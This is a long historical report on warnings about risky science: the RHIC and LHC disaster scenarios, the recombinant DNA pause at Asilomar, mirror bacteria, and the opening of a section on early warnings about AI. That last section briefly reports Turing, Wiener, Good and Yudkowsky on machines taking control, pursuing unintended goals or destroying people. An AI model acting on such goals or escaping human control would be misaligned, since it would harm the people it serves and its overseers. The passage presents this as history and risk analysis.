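According to Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets*, worried readers had inundated the magazine with mail. The editors printed Wagner's letter with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize. *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), a message to an online physics discussion list, reproduces both. Wilczek wrote that the collisions would come nowhere near making a black hole, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that they might make strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. He understood why someone might worry that a strangelet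 would convert everything around it, though he thought this implausible.

On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London picked up the story, with the headline claim that the machine could destroy the Earth (Physics World, *newspaper heightens collider fears*). Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, replied the next day that responsible scientists had already examined the question and found no chance of it (*Statement by John Marburger, Brookhaven Lab Director, On Consequences of RHIC Operations*, 1999). That month he also requested a full review from four physicists: Wilczek, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wit Busza, who led one of the experiments planned for the collider. In October the laboratory announced that they had found no danger (*Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC*, 1999).

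Wagner had studied physics, held a law degree and had worked as a radiation safety officer, so he was an outsider to particle physics in both discipline and institution. *Rebuttal to Letter in Scientific American*, which seems to be his answer to Wilczek, lists the *Titanic*, the *Hindenburg* and *Challenger* as disasters caused by arrogant experts. It omits the ships and rockets whose confident engineers were right.

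The strangelet scare, however, came from Wilczek, a physicist inside the field. Physicists had been asking for years whether their own machines could cause a disaster. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) covers earlier fears about the Bevalac, an accelerator in California.

### The three scenarios

Any mass becomes a black hole if something squeezes it into a small enough space. Nothing that falls in can escape, including light. The four reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, estimated how close a collision would come by using the ratio

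k = 2GM ÷ (Rc²)

where M is the mass of the colliding matter, R is the size of the space it occupies, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole forms when k reaches 1. They made generous assumptions and still got 10⁻²². (Their own figures for M and R actually give about 10⁻³³, so the slip did not weaken their case.)

Strangelets are harder to rule out. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists think that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable, though nobody has found any. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, which is positive. This would make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. In the worst case, the whole Earth would become a dense ball about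 100 metres across. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it and it would behave like the nucleus of an ordinary atom.

A disaster would therefore require strange matter to be stable in bulk, long-lived in small lumps, negatively charged, and possible to make in a collision. Jaffe and his colleagues thought each of these unlikely, especially the last. They compared making a strangelet to producing an ice cube in a furnace, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot. They estimated a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that the collider would make a typical kind of dangerous strangelet during its ten-year life.

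Vacuum decay would be the worst of the three. Physicists think of empty space as having a structure that might exist in several states. Our vacuum might not be in the most stable one, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it freeze. If so, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a more stable vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had studied this possibility in 1983.

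### Nature's own collisions

Hut and Rees answered their own question with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting things for billions of years. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions like RHIC's had already happened in the region of space from which a bubble could have reached us. The collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Since none of the natural collisions destroyed us, the chance that the collider would do so is at most about

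2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Those natural collisions were between iron nuclei. Heavy nuclei such as gold are rarer in cosmic rays, and the limit for them is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was meanwhile building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would accelerate two beams of protons to 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) each. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary target needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match two such beams meeting head-on. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area in square centimetres and its age in seconds gives

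5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), by CERN's safety group, concluded that natural collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes had already occurred on the Earth alone, and to about 10³¹ in the visible universe.

### Why slow particles matter

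When a cosmic ray hits a stationary atom, the products of the collision keep moving at nearly the speed of light and would cross the Earth in about a twentieth of a second. When two equal beams meet head-on, their products can be almost at rest. A dangerous object might therefore pass harmlessly through the planet if a cosmic ray made it, but stay and grow if a collider did. This difference does not matter for vacuum decay, because the bubble would expand whatever the speed of the particles that started it. For black holes and strangelets, however, the Earth's survival of cosmic rays is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it seems.

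To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe's group used the Moon, which has an iron-rich surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei there in five billion years, and the Moon has not become strange matter. But a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar soil before doing any harm. Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, avoided this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into new stars and blow them up. The observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen, and from it they calculated that the chance of a disaster during RHIC's ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

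This limit has a loophole too, because a strangelet that lasted more than about a ten-millionth of a second might be dangerous on Earth and still decay long before it reached a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways around both limits, but noted that none of them affected the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist. Measurements at RHIC later supported both the furnace comparison, which implies that the LHC is less likely to make strangelets than weaker machines, and the Moon argument's assumptions about speed.

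### How the black hole argument changed

In 1999 Jaffe and his colleagues called a collider that could come close to making black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, physicists including Steven Giddings calculated that if space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be much stronger at tiny distances, and the LHC might make a black hole every second. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that this result undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's assurance.

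CERN's first safety study, in 2003, accepted that the LHC might make black holes but said that they would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that small ones lose it fastest. Nearly all physicists believe that black holes evaporate, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit the radiation. When Wagner cited this, Unruh said that Wagner had missed the point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

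Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed that Hawking was wrong and calculated that the Earth would stop an electrically charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop heavier ones. Cosmic rays should have left many charged black holes inside the Earth and the Sun, yet both still exist. But a neutral black hole would collide with about one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it.

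White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, would be dense enough to stop black holes made by cosmic rays. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano then considered the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong, because it controls how fast a black hole grows.

- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to grow dangerous.
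- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see, some of them more than a billion years old.

Every possible distance falls into at least one of these cases. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so their errors should mostly overstate the collider's danger.

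This is much better evidence than the assurance of 1999. But the law professor Johnson (2009) noticed in *The Black Hole Case* that physicists had arrived at it by presenting each argument as beyond doubt, quietly dropping it when someone found a weakness, and presenting the next with the same confidence. Before starting their machines, the laboratories had commissioned most of this work to reassure the public. Michelangelo Mangano worked at CERN, as did four of the five members of its 2008 safety group.

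### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a writer living in Spain, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They named all three scenarios and added magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might make ordinary matter decay. The judge dismissed the case that September because the court had no jurisdiction. Opponents in Europe also failed to get an injunction, and no court ruled on the physics.

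Johnson describes the dispute as one between insiders and outsiders. No particle physicist said publicly that the LHC might be unsafe. The best-known critics were an astrophysicist, a mathematician who doubted Hawking's theory, and Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen, who was known for his work on chaos theory. Rössler had better academic credentials than Wagner, but he was not a particle physicist either.

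The insiders had an obvious stake in RHIC. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led an organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he talked to seemed to care more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively, though he agreed with them that RHIC could not make black holes.

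### How small is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, also objected to the reviews without believing that the colliders were dangerous. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the CERN theorists' limit by the world's population:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths

Nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so he thought it wrong to call the limit reassuring. The CERN theorists had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit meant that after so long a run they could no longer rule out a high probability that RHIC would have destroyed the Earth. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population.

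The first version of the Brookhaven review made a worse mistake by describing a limit of about one in 10,000, based on pessimistic assumptions, as leaving a comfortable margin of error. Kent later guessed how this had happened. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have been exposed to about 10,000 of them and would almost certainly not have survived. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the Moon would have been exposed to one on average and would have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the remark, tightened the limit about tenfold and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

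Kent suggested a limit based on British rules for nuclear waste, which did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He wanted society to agree on such limits before anyone proposed an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it. His calculation concerns the largest risk consistent with the evidence. He notes that the actual risk may be far lower, and that it is exactly zero if current theory is right.

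### The Earth's late birth

Arguments from survival also have the same weakness as extinction forecasts, which is that only survivors can check them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this problem. For black holes and strangelets, they could point to the survival of other planets and old stars, most of which are not needed for our existence. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because we would see the bubble only when it killed us.

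Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate the risk in 2005. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be unlikely if such catastrophes were frequent. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They reasoned that natural collisions outnumber a collider's by at least 1,000 to 1, so the risk from colliders is below one in a trillion per year. This method works only for events that also happen in nature, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of nuclear war, and nobody has a comparable safety argument for advanced AI.

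In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the reasoning contains a fundamental error. If black holes or asteroids destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of reaching any given age is the same no matter when it formed, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about that rate. Kent's objection is correct, but it weakens the argument less for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the space where a planet had yet to form. Kent also pointed out that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 under the most pessimistic assumptions, and he did not find 10⁻¹² reassuring.

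### When the safety argument might be wrong

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

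P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in ten thousand.

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The real risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total.

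A one-in-a-thousand chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals checked them as closely as the leading ones do. The CERN theorists' strangelet argument took about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. An argument can also be wrong because the accepted science of its time is wrong. Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated in the 19th century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.

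The result depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is much harder to estimate. In the table, the report's figure is always one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is always one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |

The last row is Ord and colleagues' own example. They admit we have very little idea what the number should be for the LHC, but think it would be overly bold to choose a low one without a substantive argument. The history of the black hole argument gives some reason to choose a lower one. The 1999 version failed, and when physicists looked again they found other reasons to think the collider was safe. But this is only one case, and it is hardly independent evidence, since the people looking wanted the machine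 to run.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though we can never rule out a mistake. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. Physicists had, however, described a way that a collider might. The remedy is to find several safety arguments that do not share the same weak points. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep their charge and get stuck in the Earth or the Sun, and that evidence from stars rules out dangerous neutral ones. If three arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion.

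### The colliders' record

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The LHC circulated its first beams in September 2008, broke down nine days later because of a faulty electrical connection, and has been colliding protons since late 2009, most recently at 13.6 TeV. The Earth's survival is only limited evidence that the colliders are safe, because we would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been one in ten million, and a few years without visible harm would not rule out a black hole that took millions of years to grow.

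The LHC's detectors have provided better evidence. Physicists have searched their data for the burst of particles that an evaporating black hole would produce and found no such burst. The mix of particles from the LHC's collisions of lead nuclei also fits the furnace model that the strangelet argument depends on. These results make the scenarios less likely without relying on the fact that we have survived, but they apply only to energies the LHC has reached.

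By this report's definitions the warning was a false alarm, mainly because of evidence from the Moon and the stars. That evidence already existed when Wagner wrote, but physicists took nine years to work out what the stars implied for black holes. A more powerful collider needs a new analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) analyzes a proposed 100 TeV collider, about seven times as powerful as the LHC. It rules out stable charged black holes and uses white dwarfs and neutron stars again to set limits on the rest.

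## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the 1970s a group of biologists feared that their own experiments, which moved genes between species, might create a new disease. They raised an alarm and stopped some of the experiments before most of the public had heard of the technique. By contrast, physicists reviewed the safety of the Brookhaven collider after an outsider's letter had caused a public scare.

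### How gene splicing works

DNA has two strands made of four chemical units, A, T, G and C. A on one strand always pairs with T on the other, and G with C. Many bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, comes from the gut bacterium *E. coli* and cuts at GAATTC. It cuts the two strands at points four units apart, so each new end has a loose tail with the sequence AATT. That tail will pair with any other tail EcoRI has made, whether the DNA came from a frog or a virus, and another enzyme then seals the join. Biologists call the product recombinant DNA.

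To copy a gene, a biologist splices it into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into *E. coli*. A plasmid is a small loop of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome. The bacterium copies the gene each time it divides, so one cell soon becomes billions that all carry it.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made the first recombinant DNA in 1971 by joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, according to the Science History Institute's *Paul Berg*. Nobody yet knew that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky tails when it cuts DNA, so his group had to add their own, a run of As on one molecule and a run of Ts on the other. In 1972 his student Janet Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, discovered EcoRI's sticky tails, which made this step unnecessary. Their discovery made it possible, at least in theory, to splice together DNA from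 any sources, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Synthesis, Tumor Viruses, and Recombinant DNA, 1959-1975*.

### From a phone call to a pause

Mertz had planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* to study how the virus causes tumours. In June 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread a cause of cancer from person to person. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) quotes him as calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

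The evidence about SV40 was mixed. Some early polio vaccine had contained the virus, and researchers found no change in cancer rates among several million recipients. But when Berg had his staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had been getting into people who worked in the lab.

Berg dismissed Pollack's worry at first, then consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment within months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he had never meant to put his spliced DNA into bacteria. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) uses a 1977 interview with Mertz to show that doing exactly that was her thesis project.

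Other researchers soon did similar work with different genes. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, and that *E. coli* had copied the combined plasmid. Two younger scientists asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for help. The conference's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote to the Academy's president that some of the new molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

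The committee published its answer in *Science* in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already carry
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

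The eleven people who signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would mean losing some worthwhile research. They gave no probability or date, and asked for experiments to measure the hazard. Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, had said that famine was certain. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause.

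Francis Crick, who had worked out DNA's structure with Watson, refused to discuss recombinant DNA in public, but he privately saw reason for caution. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, found a letter in which Crick said he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* but would take the risk with fruit fly genes.

### What the conference agreed

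About 150 scientists, mostly American, met for three and a half days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose whom to invite. Sixteen journalists came too, on condition that they published nothing until the end. The biologist David Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Most participants at Asilomar agreed that the work should resume under safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment combined physical barriers, which keep microbes in the lab, with biological ones, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside it.

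| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Lab coats, no eating or smoking | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, cabinets for work that makes spray | Ordinary strains until safer ones exist |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps germs in | Strains that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
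| High | Work that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste | Tested strains that can grow only in a laboratory |

The statement recommended postponing some experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous germs. It called its categories provisional and predicted that later evidence would move experiments to higher or lower ones.

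The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this into rules in June 1976. The rules rated physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the lab. Large cultures needed stricter treatment than small ones because more bacteria would survive a spill. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about 100 would survive a spill of 10 millilitres (10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸) and about 100,000 would survive a spill of 10 litres.

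### Critics who wanted a wider question

The rules were meant to stop germs from escaping and making people ill, and several eminent biologists thought this aim too narrow. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had first shown that DNA contains equal amounts of A and T, and of G and C, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". He also objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments were writing the rules. Robert Sinsheimer, who led the biology division at Caltech, feared that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms would break a natural barrier, with effects on evolution that nobody could foresee. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, warned of new cancers and epidemics.

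Sinsheimer's fear has mostly faded, because biologists found that genes cross between distant species in nature too. Chargaff's complaint about who wrote the rules has held up better. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that the organisers deliberately left out ethics and law, partly for lack of time and partly because uses such as altering human genes were too remote. But commercial use was not remote, since Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had called for. Cobb also notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar and could have added to the discussion of deliberate misuse.

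In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the dispute became a local political issue. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard, who was married to Wald. Mayor Alfred Vellucci read about the plan in a newspaper in June 1976 and held public hearings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most crowded cities in the country. The council stopped all such research for three months and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers and doctors, to assess the danger.

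In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work go on under the NIH rules with some additions. The council adopted the board's recommendations and prohibited P4 research. Baltimore complained that Cambridge now forbade experiments that were legal elsewhere. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space in other laboratories until their own was ready.

### Testing the fear

Berg and his colleagues were insiders in gene splicing, but few of them knew much about how germs infect people. Fredrickson writes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes. The Asilomar statement admitted this and asked for joint research with specialists in bacterial infection.

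Those specialists were much less worried when they considered the question. Laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, cultured from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s. After half a century in laboratories, it could no longer settle in a healthy gut. The specialists agreed almost unanimously that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make it cause disease, because causing disease usually takes many genes working together. By about 1978, researchers had published more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA, with no sign of harm. By then, members of Berg's committee were drafting a letter in which they called their own earlier fears exaggerated.

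Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the fear directly in mice, using polyoma, a relative of SV40 that infects mice very easily. If bacteria carrying a virus's genes could infect people, bacteria carrying polyoma's genes should infect mice.

Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, first tested the virus's DNA without its protein coat and found it 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the whole virus when injected. Mice stayed healthy after eating microgram amounts, at least a thousand times the dose that caused infection by injection. In a maximum-containment laboratory, the researchers then spliced the virus's genes into weakened K-12 bacteria and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. The mice did not become infected. Purified recombinant DNA could infect mice by injection if it held two copies of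 the virus's genes end to end, but much less readily than the virus itself. The virus's genes were therefore less dangerous in these bacteria than in the natural virus.

The historian Susan Wright has criticised the design. According to Grist, she found a transcript of the planning meeting in which scientists admitted that known pathogens would make a better test, but chose weakened bacteria because they wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". Wright also says that some test animals developed tumours and that no major journal published this. The team published work on hamsters in 1979, so her accusation of secrecy looks weaker than her criticism of the design. She is right that a test of weakened K-12 shows little about other bacteria, but most laboratories were using K-12, and the rules required weakened strains for the riskier work.

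NIH relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978 and kept revising them every few months. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that "literally millions of experiments" had been done without a documented hazard to public health, and that most experiments no longer needed regulation. Recombinant DNA is now used to make human insulin in bacteria.

### False alarm or sound precaution?

The evidence suggests that the safeguards, unlike the ozone treaty, did not avert a disaster, because they were largely lifted and no disaster followed. The same kind of experiment went from forbidden to routine within a few years, and high-school pupils now do it. With the year 2000 problem, by contrast, hardly anyone could compare repaired systems with similar ones left alone.

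Almost from the start, Watson thought the pause was a mistake. He called it "a silly emotional response" (Distillations). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes his campaign from 1975 against any law on the subject. His best argument is that the scientists' caution frightened people. In 1981, when a company wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge, an alderman asked how residents should feel if scientists themselves had been afraid five years earlier, and the company gave up on the site.

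Berg and Singer accept that those who saw no risk were correct, but still defend the pause. They think it earned scientists enough trust to avoid restrictive national laws, and that the rules did little lasting damage because they could be loosened as evidence came in. They are judging their own decision, but writers with less at stake have reached similar views. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), written for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall called the fears "greatly overstated" and the episode a success. Scheffler found that strict local rules even attracted business. The biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the city had settled its rules, while neighbouring towns might still impose new ones.

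Yi is more skeptical of self-regulation. Scientists racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules, and Yi doubts that the technology was effectively regulated at all. If Yi is right, the safeguards contributed even less to the good safety record.

By this report's definitions, the warning was a false alarm for ordinary gene splicing in K-12. The pause was still reasonable, since nobody in 1974 had the evidence that later settled the question, and the most restrictive period lasted only a few years. The safety record of ordinary gene splicing doesn't cover the experiments that the Asilomar conference put off. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single mouse gene to the mousepox virus made it kill even some vaccinated mice. The danger depends mostly on which organism and genes someone uses, so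 it was a mistake in the 1970s to fear the technique in general.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only left-handed amino acids to build proteins and only right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

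The authors argued that such a bacterium could escape most of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Immune systems recognise germs by the shape of their molecules and cut up their proteins with enzymes, and both steps would largely fail. Viruses that kill bacteria could not multiply in a mirror cell. The bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread without limit. Much of its food would have the wrong handedness, but the authors explained in a 299-page technical report that it might not starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness and ordinary bacteria can already live on them.

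They thought that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away, and asked scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Like Berg, some of them gave up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

The proposal gained support quickly. Participants at the Asilomar anniversary conference in February 2025 backed it, and later that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists also met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to draw the line. The dispute is mostly about mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists who issued the warning did not want to restrict these molecules, but some chemists fear that rules against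 mirror cells will spread to their work.

Asilomar gives some reason to doubt the warning about mirror life, because it shows that specialists can overestimate a danger in their own field. But the group that gave this warning included immunologists, ecologists and experts on plant disease, whose kinds of knowledge Berg's committee had mostly lacked. Anyone weighing insiders' warnings about AI might look for a similar range of expertise. The pause on mirror life also holds up less research, since nobody can yet do the forbidden experiment.

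The warning about mirror bacteria will be harder to test than Berg's. Rowe and Martin could put a mouse virus into bacteria and test the result on mice, but no one can test mirror bacteria on mice without first making them, which the authors say nobody should do. Researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for example by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. Until they have done more of this, the warning remains unresolved.

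## Who warned about AI, and from what position

Many people who build AI now warn about it, much as Paul Berg and his colleagues raised the alarm about their own gene-splicing experiments. Founders of computing gave the first warnings about AI. A small group outside AI research spent years developing those warnings into a detailed argument, which prominent AI researchers began to repeat from about 2014. The popular account, that the fear came from science fiction and internet hobbyists and that scientists took it up only recently, is half right.

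### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) trace the idea of such risks to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote about it in 1863. The first computer scientist they list is Alan Turing. He had worked out the theory of the computer in 1936, and by 1951 he was using one of the earliest machines at Manchester. That year he told an audience there that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. In a radio talk the same year, he said that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years.

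Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. He argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for anyone to correct it, so its makers had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in the same journal that September, arguing that a machine can only carry out its programmers' intentions. His reply only partly answered Wiener, since a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody wanted.

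In 1965 I. J. Good, a statincian who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave people far behind. He was mostly enthusiastic. His article opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early, and he mentions only in passing that it would have to be docile enough to stay under control. According to James Barrat's 2013 book on AI risk, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

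These three were eminent and worked in or near the field. Their colleagues were divided. In 1973 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked whether intelligent machines might take over human affairs, about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. But hardly anyone did research on the problem, and for the next quarter of a century it was mainly novelists who wrote about it.

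### The people who developed the argument

Vernor Vinge was a novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. At a symposium in March 1993, he forecast that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky never attended high school or university. In 2000 he helped found a non-profit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligent machine. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be fatal unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. In a 2008 book chapter he argued that it could destroy people without hating them, because it could have another use for the atoms in their bodies.

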